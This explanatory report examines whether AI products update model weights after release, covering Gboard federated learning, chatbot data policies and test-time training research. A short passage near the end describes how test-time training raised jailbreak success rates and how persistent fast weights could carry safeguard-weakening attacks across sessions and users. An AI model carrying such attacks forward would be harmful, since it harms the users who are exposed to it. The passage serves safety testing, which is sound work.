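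| Apple news and speech tuning | Scores for trial settings | No, only the settings | Phones test, Apple chooses |
| Apple Intelligence polling | Noisy answers | Only if Apple trains on the resulting data | Apple's servers |

### What users and researchers can see

Most people won't notice when their keyboard gets a new model. Apple collects data only from users who opt in, whereas Gboard users can opt out of federated training. MacRumors (2017) reported that iPhone users could go to the analytics section of their privacy settings to find the differentially private records sent to Apple. Those records show what a phone contributed, but not when its keyboard last received new weights.

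Changes are easier to detect in a phone keyboard's model than in a chatbot's, because a model that runs on the phone is stored there. Gboard's 2018 model was a 1.4-megabyte file. A researcher able to extract such files could save a copy every week and compare the copies byte by byte. Any difference would show that the model had changed, without the need for statistics. The researcher could also run both versions on the same thousand sentences and count how often the top suggestion differs. Testing the files directly would separate a new shared model from the keyboard's personal learning, which can change suggestions while the shared file stays the same.

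The comparison wouldn't show why the weights changed. Google might have trained on newer typing, on different synthetic data or with more noise, and any of these could change nearly every weight. One phone also isn't enough to date a release, because models differ by language and country and Google tests new ones on some users first.

Google's public log provides some information about training that the model file on a phone does not. Under the old system, phone owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own device, but not what ran on Google's servers. Outsiders can now read the program that is allowed to train on uploaded data and check how it adds noise, even if they don't own a participating phone. They could learn from the log that Google was preparing to train a keyboard model, and from a phone that a new model had arrived. To prove that the training run produced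 that model, they would also need Google to publish a fingerprint of the finished weights.

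## Data policies as indirect evidence

Chatbot companies publish nothing like Google's log of permitted keyboard training, but they do explain in their privacy notices whether they may train on people's conversations. A company would need that permission to run a loop like Cursor's on consumer chats. The permission is weak evidence of such a loop, though, because the largest American chatbot companies all appear to claim it, and most have given no other sign of retraining a released model every few hours or days.

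### What companies may do with a chat

OpenAI makes the most direct statement, writing in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026) that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. Microsoft trains on people's conversations with the consumer version of its assistant, Copilot, also unless they opt out. xAI (2025) tells users of its chatbot Grok that it may train on their prompts and Grok's replies. Google trains on the chats that people save in its Gemini app, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would soon train on EU users' questions to its assistant. Cursor may train on customers' code, prompts and actions in the editor if they turn off its Privacy Mode setting, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

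Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI do not train on business customers' data by default, although OpenAI lets organisations opt in to sharing it. Google has separate terms for work and school accounts, and Cursor turns on Privacy Mode by default for teams.

These exclusions limit the data a company collects, but the people they cover can still be served updated weights. Although Microsoft doesn't train on Copilot conversations from Brazil or South Korea, people there may use models trained on conversations from elsewhere. A team in Privacy Mode should contribute nothing to Cursor's training loop, yet its members could have received the loop's checkpoints if they used Auto.

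AI companies can often train on feedback from users who have opted out of training. A Gemini user can switch off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats and allows training on them. But if that user sends feedback, Google also collects their chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files, and may use them to improve its models. xAI may also train on feedback from people who have opted out. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the user's ID, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. In 2024, Anthropic kept such feedback for ten years.

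Meta gives people less control than the others. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, found no clear way for users of Meta's chatbot to opt out of having their data used for training. Since late 2025, Facebook's privacy policy has covered the prompts people send to Meta's AI, the replies and any feedback (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

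| Company | How a consumer refuses training | How long the company keeps chats | Feedback buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data controls or the privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Ratings were part of the reward for GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Model improvement setting | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Whole conversation kept up to 5 years, may be used in training |
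| Google | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default, up to 3 years after human review, 72 hours with the setting off | Used even with the setting off |
| Meta | No clear route, according to King and colleagues | As long as Meta needs them | Collected with prompts and replies |
| xAI | Turn off "Improve the model" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | May be used even after an opt-out |
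| Microsoft | Setting in Copilot | 18 months by default | Models can learn from combined ratings |
| Cursor | Turn on Privacy Mode | No period stated | Editor actions may be used |

Which conversations an opt-out covers also varies by company. At OpenAI and xAI, opting out applies to new conversations. Microsoft also applies it to past ones, and takes up to 30 days to do so across its systems. Anthropic also stops using earlier chats, but only for future training. It explains in *How long do you store my data?* that the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

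### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to have the strictest policy of these companies, training on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training, including on coding sessions in Claude Code. For people who agreed, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years. The new terms covered new chats and old ones that a user resumed.

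Anthropic gave two reasons. More real conversations would help it detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms about harmless chats, and would improve the coding, analysis and reasoning of future Claude models. Users first had until 28 September to make a choice, and Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October. After that, nobody could continue using Claude without choosing.

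Critics objected to how Anthropic asked users for permission to train on their chats. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* reports that the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, so anyone who pressed the button without looking further agreed to training. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, but Wheeler (2025) of Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, classed it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues argued more broadly that most people never change a default and few can know what they are agreeing to when they let a company train on their chats.

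A screen that everyone must answer gives better notice than a setting buried in a menu. But because the answer is already filled in, a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence of what users wanted.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes in January and July 2026, and in July the company repeated that users can control whether it trains on their conversations. It also doesn't use incognito chats for training. However, it may use conversations that its safety systems flag to train the models that enforce its usage rules, whatever the user chose.

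None of this suggests that the currently deployed Claude model learns from users' chats. Anthropic asked for the data to build future models, and its promise to API customers about pinned snapshots remains in effect.

### How researchers have compared the policies

King and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and took Anthropic's later switch into account. They followed the links from each company's main privacy policy, then opened an account with each chatbot to find further notices. They sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. They avoided using language models for this because of the risk of invented findings.

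The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, before training. Four of the six appeared to include teenagers' chats. Readers often had to look well beyond the main policy to learn any of this, and the researchers needed six documents for OpenAI.

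The evidence for Amazon is thinner than that conclusion suggests. King and colleagues' summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified" because the company's written policies don't mention AI training. They relied on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company may keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models".

More generally, they treat "may" as "does" unless a company rules the practice out. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to type their medical history into a chatbot, but it doesn't work as a measure of what companies do, because lawyers normally write policies to permit anything the engineers might want to do later.

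The study also contains an example of the opposite error. King and colleagues found no clear statement in OpenAI's privacy documents from May 2025 on whether the company trained on user feedback, although OpenAI stated in its report on GPT-4o that same month that it did.

Asking developers directly doesn't always help either. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on disclosure, xAI scored zero for disclosing which of its products supply the most usage data for training. The entry quotes general wording about the content users may provide but includes nothing about how much of it is used for training.

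### Why permission says so little about speed

Terms that permit training on consumer chats are weak evidence that a company retrains its released models, because companies also want chats for their next model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot companies retrain their released models every day on consumer chats, and all 100 have permission in their terms. If 90% of the other 900 have it too, then 910 companies have permission, and 11% of them retrain daily. Before reading any terms, the best estimate for a company picked at random was 10%. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever nearly every company asks for the same permission.

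A policy against training on customer data is more informative than one that permits it. If a company rules out training on its business customers' data, and keeps its word, its models do not learn from that data.

Cursor is a useful test of whether data policies reveal weight updates, because its update loop is known from other sources. In September 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, captured the sentence in which Cursor reserves the right to use customers' data "to improve our AI features and train our models". Other companies use much the same words. The sentence is equally consistent with Cursor updating a model every five hours and with it using the data once a year.

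Even the more suggestive phrases in these policies could be true if the companies never updated a model's weights after release. Anthropic's reference to "future Claude models" is consistent with using chats only to train the next model. Google has human reviewers rate some Gemini chats and write better answers, which it uses to help its models "respond better in the future", and a new model could do that. OpenAI's sentence about further training sounds closer to continuous updating, but ChatGPT is a product that can improve when OpenAI swaps in a new model. Meta writes that people's interactions allow "continuous improvement of AI features", which might mean only better system prompts.

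OpenAI comes closest to describing changes to a released model when it lists "ongoing evaluation and improvement after deployment" as a stage in developing its foundation models. Its record with GPT-4o fits that description, but OpenAI doesn't specify a method or interval there.

A company must hold data while it trains on it, but a fast training loop needs the data only briefly, so even a short retention period doesn't rule out frequent updates. If each cycle took five hours, the 72 hours for which Google keeps a Gemini chat with Keep Activity off would cover 14 cycles, Anthropic's 30 days would cover 144, and five years would cover 8,760. Google says it doesn't train on those 72-hour chats unless the user sends feedback, so this comparison is only about time.

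Very long retention fits slow development slightly better than frequent updates. A conversation from 2025 records the choices of a model that may have left service by 2026, so it is less useful for online reinforcement learning. It can still supply a good example for supervised fine-tuning or a realistic test question, or help train a safety filter. A company could also use each chat twice, first in a quick update and years later in a new model, so five-year retention doesn't rule out a loop of frequent updates. The actual retention period can also differ from the stated one. At one point OpenAI warned that "recent legal developments" might affect how long it kept data from some services.

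The delay between a chat and the first deployed model that could have learned from it is more useful to know, but no company in the table gives it in its privacy terms. It depends on how often the company collects data for an update and how long training and testing then take. If a company collects data every two months and needs another month to finish, a chat reaches a released model after one to three months. A delay of about that length is plausible for ChatGPT in the GPT-4o period. With Cursor's loop, a programmer could in principle have used a model in the evening that had trained on their work from that morning.

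Microsoft allows itself 30 days to apply an opt-out, which suggests a slower process than Cursor's. At Cursor's pace, 144 updates could go out in that time. But 30 days is an upper limit, and a large company may set such a limit generously.

In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, told individual users of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, that it would train on their interactions from 24 April unless they opted out. This data includes the suggestions users accept or edit and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In a separate post, GitHub said it had already begun training on interactions from Microsoft employees over the previous year, and that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages.

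GitHub reports that it changed a model by training it on recorded use, and that this improved the behaviour it had recorded. It doesn't say how large the gain was, how often it updated the model or whose acceptance rates it measured. GitHub trained on employees' interactions before asking consumers for theirs, so a company can update a model from its own staff's use without changing its public terms.

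Regulators could in principle determine what privacy notices leave unclear. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against three companies that trained AI systems on personal information, ordering them to delete the data and the resulting algorithms. When King and colleagues wrote, it had taken no such action against a large language model developer over privacy.

In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards without users installing anything, which suggested a change on the company's side. SpaceXAI said it would delete all user data uploaded until then. Customers could have discovered the excess uploads by monitoring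 what left their computers, but they have no comparable way to observe whether a company has trained on the code it receives.

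## Test-time training: experiments and the search for products that use it

In test-time training, a program turns the user's input into a practice exercise, adjusts some of the model's weights so that it does better on the exercise, and uses the adjusted weights for the rest of the request. A company could therefore train on a conversation without storing it. Researchers have made test-time training work with models of up to about 120 billion weights, but there is little public evidence of products that use it.

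### Training on the prompt

For text, the exercise can be the same one as in the model's original training, predicting the next token. A model that trains on its prompt reads one chunk at a time. After each chunk, the program measures how badly the model predicted the tokens in it and changes the weights to reduce that error:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_t)$$

Here $W_t$ is the set of adjustable weights used during chunk $t$, $\ell_t$ is the prediction error on that chunk, $\nabla \ell_t$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The model reads the next chunk with the new weights.

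A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose it predicts the next number in a sequence by multiplying the current number by $W$, and its original training left $W$ at 1, so it always predicts no change. A user sends 1, 2, 4, 8. If $\ell$ is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.05, updating after each of the three transitions raises $W$ to 1.05, then 1.24, then 1.85. The adapted model predicts 14.8 as the next number, which is much closer to 16, the number that continues the pattern, than the frozen model's prediction of 8.

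Large models adjust only some of their weights this way. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) distinguishes fast weights, which change as the model processes each sequence, from slow weights, which stay fixed after the original training. The provider uses one set of slow weights for everyone. Each request has its own fast weights, and in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) these return to their starting values before the next sequence. In the example, the next user would start with $W = 1$ again.

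Test-time training depends heavily on the starting weights. Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) optimize the starting weights so that the model adapts well. During the original training, their program lets the model adapt to a text, adds up its errors along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to improve the next adaptation. In a toy network with no other memory, adapting from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, while adapting from weights trained this way worked almost as well as letting the network look back at the whole text.

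### From regression to puzzles

Tandon and colleagues trace test-time training to locally weighted regression, a statistical method from the 1970s that fits a new model to the stored examples most similar to each case. In 2020 Yu Sun and others trained neural networks on the test input itself. That input has no labelled answer, so the program makes a training task from it, for example by hiding part of it for the network to fill in. This can help a great deal when the inputs differ from the network's original training data.

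In 2024 Sun and others built the method into language models as a layer whose memory is a small network. For each token, the layer computes a key and a value, roughly a label and the content filed under it, and trains the small network to produce the value from the key. The memory module in Google's Titans trains on the same kind of task.

Other researchers trained models on one puzzle at a time. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to The Decoder's *MIT's test-time training makes AI language models better at solving hard puzzles*, a team at MIT made practice questions by hiding one pair at a time, then made more by rotating and mirroring the grids. The team trained a separate LoRA adapter for every puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness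 of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* reports that a model with 8 billion weights solved 53.0% of the public validation puzzles, up to six times the accuracy of models with only the usual fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on those first.

### Long documents

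An ordinary transformer keeps a record of every token and consults all of it for each new one, so it slows down as the text gets longer. TTT-E2E, a model by Tandon and colleagues, can look back directly at only the most recent 8,000 tokens. Earlier text can affect its predictions only through the weights, which the program updates after every 1,000 tokens. Reading 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes about 128 updates.

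The updates change one type of layer in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second layer of the same type that never changes, to protect what the model learned in its original training. In a version with 760 million weights, the updates could change 88 million, or about 12%.

The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues compared TTT-E2E with an ordinary transformer and five designs that need less computation. Its prediction error was lower than the ordinary transformer's by a steady margin from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two of the five, fell behind as texts grew longer. It also processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast as the ordinary transformer. The gain in accuracy was small. For the 760-million-weight model at 8,000 tokens, the error was 2.805, against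 2.827 for the ordinary transformer, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 5.9% to 6.05%.

TTT-E2E did badly at finding one detail, such as a pass key, in a long text. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the ordinary transformer found the key 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. TTT-E2E can look back over a window of 8,000 tokens, which is also about 6% of the text. At 64,000 tokens it scored 13%, and the window covered 12.5%. So the model seems to have found the key only when it was still in the window, and the weight updates seem to have preserved almost nothing of it. The updates capture the general meaning of a text but not exact details, so a chatbot would still need another way to look up a phone number from page 3.

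Most of the added computing time comes before release. Rehearsing the adaptation made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer at 8,000 tokens, around the length developers use for most of their training. At 128,000 tokens, training was 1.2 times faster. The researchers call the slowdown a significant limitation and suggest starting from an already trained transformer. They tested only models without the post-training that produces a usable chatbot, so their results don't show the effect of fast weights on refusals or instruction-following.

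Later papers mostly try to fit fast weights into existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names three barriers: current models have the wrong architecture, the updates are inefficient, and the practice exercise doesn't match the model's real task. *Select-TTT* (2026) adds that many versions need new types of layer and training from scratch, which takes a lot of computation, and that updating after every token prevents parallel processing. Updating once per chunk is faster, but the model then reads each chunk with slightly outdated weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) puts a small fast weight inside a model's existing layers and uses a formula to write the prompt into it in one step, before the model starts its answer. The model still needs further training beforehand to use it.

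### Google's Nested Learning

In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe the ordinary transformer as a combination of two extremes, with attention layers that adapt to every token and long-term knowledge layers that never change after training. Their prototype, Hope, has memory blocks that update at several rates in between. The faster blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slower ones keep knowledge longer and can partly restore what the faster ones have lost.

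According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several other designs, and it was more accurate on common-sense questions. Hope and Titans also beat Mamba 2 and an earlier form of test-time training at finding details in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, told the same publication that the results don't solve forgetting but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it. Behrouz and colleagues modelled Hope on the brain's immediate storage of memories and left out the slower offline consolidation. The Google method of October 2026 adds a similar step in a scheduled offline phase.

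### Training on one hard problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on a single unsolved problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They chose problems whose solutions a computer could score, such as by measuring how fast a program runs. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 solutions, often starting from a promising earlier one. TTT-Discover then scored them and updated the adapter to make the best ones more likely.

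Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. If three attempts score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so ordinary training would encourage both the 0.5 and the 0.6. TTT-Discover instead computes $e^{\beta R}$ for each score $R$, divides it by the average of $e^{\beta R}$ across the attempts and subtracts 1. With $\beta = 10$, the three attempts get about -0.99, -0.20 and +1.18, so training encourages only the best one. Another term limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

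| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program on an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 μs | N/A | 2,198 μs |
| GPU program on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 μs | N/A | 1,161 μs |
| Past AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
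| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | N/A | 0.71 |

The size of the improvement varies a lot. The A100 program ran about twice as fast as the best human version, but the contest score was only 65 points higher out of more than half a million. A run cost about $500, or 2 cents per attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested OpenEvolve, a method that leaves the model frozen and puts earlier attempts into the prompt. They note that its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room before the model finished. The comparison therefore probably overstates TTT-Discover's advantage.

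A later experiment casts doubt on whether the weights need to change. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compared test-time training with giving a frozen model notes on what had succeeded and failed in earlier attempts. The notes produced better results in every setting, across two search methods, three models and five tasks. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they also cut computation by 83% to 85% and running time, excluding scoring, by 48% to 58%. All five tasks were mathematical, so the notes might do less well on GPU programs or biology. But a company that wanted its product to improve during a long job would have good reason to try notes first.

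Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, reduce the computation needed for test-time training by updating only a small model, which proposes strategies. A much larger model, whose weights stay fixed, turns the strategies into complete solutions. The researchers report strong results on problems including packing puzzles and GPU programming.

Another group let a model edit its weights directly, without gradient steps. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open 27-billion-weight model that could inspect its weights, change some and test the result. The best edit raised its score on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five, and the three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the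 gains didn't accumulate. The setup resembles a developer's experiment more than a model answering a user, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

### Which products update weights while answering

No developer is known to have said that its general-purpose chatbot updates weights while answering a request. A provider could be using fast weights on its own servers without customers knowing, since they would still see only text. But researchers in the field also write as if the practice hasn't arrived. Behrouz and colleagues, writing from Google, call language models "largely static" after deployment. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* treats learning from deployment as something still to come. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted, according to Transformer, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, which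 is a forecast about research, not a description of a product.

The closest case among language models is Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In *Aristotle* (October 2025), Harmonic says it uses test-time training "when deploying Aristotle at large scales". The system tries to prove a theorem and the smaller results the proof might need. If the theorem remains unproved, Harmonic retrains the model on those attempts and tries again. Harmonic used this method at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Aristotle solved five of the six problems. It also says that before the contest, test-time training let Aristotle solve hard problems that the version without it couldn't solve with the same amount of search.

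Anyone can send a problem to Aristotle through a public API, and *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes its use on an olympiad problem about a grasshopper. It is unclear from Harmonic's statement whether ordinary API requests are large enough to trigger retraining. In a forum exchange from January 2026, Bbbbbbbbba and Kudryashov (2026) discuss a request that hit its computing limit after a wait of a few hours. An automatic message told the user to resubmit the problem with the partial proof attached. Since progress passes to the next request as text, Harmonic probably doesn't keep weights trained for one user's problem, though the model could still have trained during those hours.

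Test-time training is more firmly documented in a product that doesn't handle language, Nixtla's TimeGPT, which forecasts series of numbers such as monthly airline passengers. According to Nixtla's *Fine-tuning Tutorial TimeGPT*, a customer who sets the option finetune_steps to 10 makes the model train for ten rounds on the data in the request before producing the forecast. The documentation for nixtlar, a package for using the service from the programming language R, describes another setting that controls how many weights change, from a few up to all of them. By default, TimeGPT doesn't train on the request. Nixtla has a separate function for saving a tuned model and reusing it, so it probably discards the changes made during a forecast, although the tutorial doesn't say so.

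This fits Tandon and colleagues' definition of test-time training, which covers any training on a learning problem built from the individual case. Such a service is easier to offer for forecasts than for chat because the customer's past data contains the right answers, and the customer can run the forecast with and without training to see which is more accurate.

On 5 November 2026 Cognitum One (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents, announced that its on-device engine "adapts locally" through a technique it calls MicroLoRA. The name suggests small adapters that change on the customer's machine. But this is a claim in a press release, and it is unclear from the wording whether the weights change during a request, between requests or only when an administrator chooses.

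Customers can also build the training loop themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on Tinker, a commercial service for training models. Tinker supplies the computing and the customer decides when to train, so it isn't evidence that any provider updates a model on its own initiative.

### Whether a model with fast weights is fixed

Suppose a chatbot used fast weights and wiped them after every request. Its developer could still fairly describe the model as fixed. If $W_0$ stands for the starting weights, $x$ for the input and $U$ for the update rule, the model adapts its weights to $U(W_0, x)$ and its answer is

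$$f\big(x;\,U(W_0, x)\big).$$

Only $x$ in this formula varies between users or from day to day. Two people who send the same text would get the same answer, apart from the usual randomness and serving differences, and one person's request could not affect another's. Text in the context window also affects only the request that contains it.

Fast weights and context are also hard to distinguish mathematically. Tandon and colleagues note that if the small network in a 2024-style memory layer is linear, the layer is the same as DeltaNet, an existing design that its makers did not present as test-time training. They add that developers have tested a related design, Gated DeltaNet, at large scale in the model Kimi Linear. Ordinary attention fits the same framework with a different type of memory. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats a model's running state and its adapted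 weights as the same thing. If temporary fast weights counted as changes to a model, many models that nobody regards as learning during use would also count as changing.

A model that trains at test time is fixed only if its update rule is fixed too. In the one-weight example, setting the learning rate to zero changes the prediction from 14.8 to 8, although the stored weight is still 1. If a provider raised the learning rate but kept the same weight file, the model would change, and comparing the weight files would not reveal it.

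Safety testers would also have to test the model after it has adapted, because the adapted weights generate the answer. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) found that training on the user's prompt alone, with no harmful data, raised the average success rate of attacks on several open models from 4% to 17%. Those models had not been trained to make such updates, so the figure may not apply to a design like TTT-E2E. Yu Sun, who led the TTT-E2E project, told VentureBeat that changing weights during deployment is mathematically safer than it appears. Testers could measure the effect on safety by placing the same harmful requests after short and long inputs, with the updates switched on and off.

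Developers have a reason to stop wiping the fast weights. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot control experiment where performance improved much more when the researchers never reset the model. If a chatbot kept its fast weights between sessions, its answers would depend on everything it had processed before. In the one-weight example, $W$ would stay at 1.85 after the first user's sequence. If the next sequence were 5, 5, 5, the model would predict 9.2 after the first 5, while the model that testers had examined would predict 5.

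Testing would then have to cover what a model has read as well as the prompts it receives. A model could read three documents from a set of 100 in 970,200 different sequences, and each could leave slightly different weights. Testers could run the same safety questions after a few hundred realistic histories, but they would need to check the worst results as well as the average. Goodhart argues that users trust static weights because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today", and that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different people.

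Attacks would also last longer. When fast weights are temporary, text that weakens a model's safeguards does so only until the request ends, but persistent fast weights would carry the damage into the next session, and to other people if they shared the same fast weights. As with ByteDance's recommenders, engineers would need good records to identify the model behind a past answer, in this case a saved copy of the fast weights or every input that produced them. Regular resets to $W_0$ would limit the damage but would also erase anything useful the model had learned since the last reset.

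## Models that learn from one user or customer

To keep what a model has learned from one customer, a company must store the changed weights. Storing a full copy of a large model for every customer would be very expensive, so companies usually leave the shared model frozen and train an adapter for each customer. Unlike fast weights, an adapter normally lasts until the company replaces or deletes it.

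### How an adapter stores a change

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stores the change to a matrix as the product of two much thinner ones. If $W$ is a frozen matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and the adapter needs $r(m+n)$ numbers, while the full matrix has $mn$.

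Suppose $W$ has three rows and three columns, $B$ is the column (1, 2, 0) and $A$ is the row (0.1, 0, -0.2). Adding their product $BA$ to $W$ changes the first row by 0.1, 0 and -0.2, changes the second by twice as much and leaves the third alone. Storing $A$ and $B$ takes six numbers instead of nine, which saves little. The saving is much larger for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, where an adapter of rank 16 needs 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

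The adapter's small size limits what it can do, because its change to every row has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows. Transformer reports that adapters work for small updates but not for larger changes in skill. It also cites Google's Vertex AI, which lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. Vertex AI customers decide whether to train, whereas the startup Trajectory retrains a client's model automatically. Apple combines a frozen, compressed model with swappable adapters, and a provider can use the same design to serve many customers at once.

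Claude and ChatGPT store information about a user as text, as Transformer explained in January 2026. Experiments on storing this information in the model's weights instead have used small models and mostly simulated users.

### Learning from the next message

One person rarely gives enough thumbs-up ratings to train a model, but people often reply when an answer is wrong or badly written. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn those replies into a training signal. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no.

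The training program shows the same model the question again, this time with the complaint included, and recalculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's next message and $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer, the signal for that token is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, and the complaint lowers that to 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about -1.8, so training makes the comma less likely in similar situations. If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.6, its signal is about +0.2 and training slightly reinforces it. When the next message changes the subject, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing from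 it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used about 14,000 conversations from a subset curated for signs of what users thought of the answers, then repeated the test with 14,000 chosen at random. The table gives the percentage scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

| Test | Before training | After curated chats | After random chats |
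|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on curated chats produced modest gains, while random chats produced smaller gains and slightly lower performance in maths and coding. The improvement seems to come from the users' replies. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to copy the answers in the curated chats, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Training it on the replies instead raised the score to 46.1.

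This experiment trained one shared model on many people's old conversations. To test adaptation to one person, the researchers had a second model play a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. The adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. But the model that played the user also judged the comparisons, so the test may reward the same quirks as the training. An unadapted model with the user's preferences written into its prompt did about as well, though a real product would first have to discover those preferences.

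In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared weight updates with memory tools. They trained the model behind OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, while simulated users interacted with it. A separate model read each user's next message and classified the agent's last step as good, bad or neutral. If the message contained a correction, that model also turned it into a short hint, and training moved the agent towards what it would have written given the hint. The weights changed after every 16 samples.

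The simulated users were a student who wanted homework that didn't look as if AI had written it, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row. The figures are averages over the three users and five runs.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
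|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

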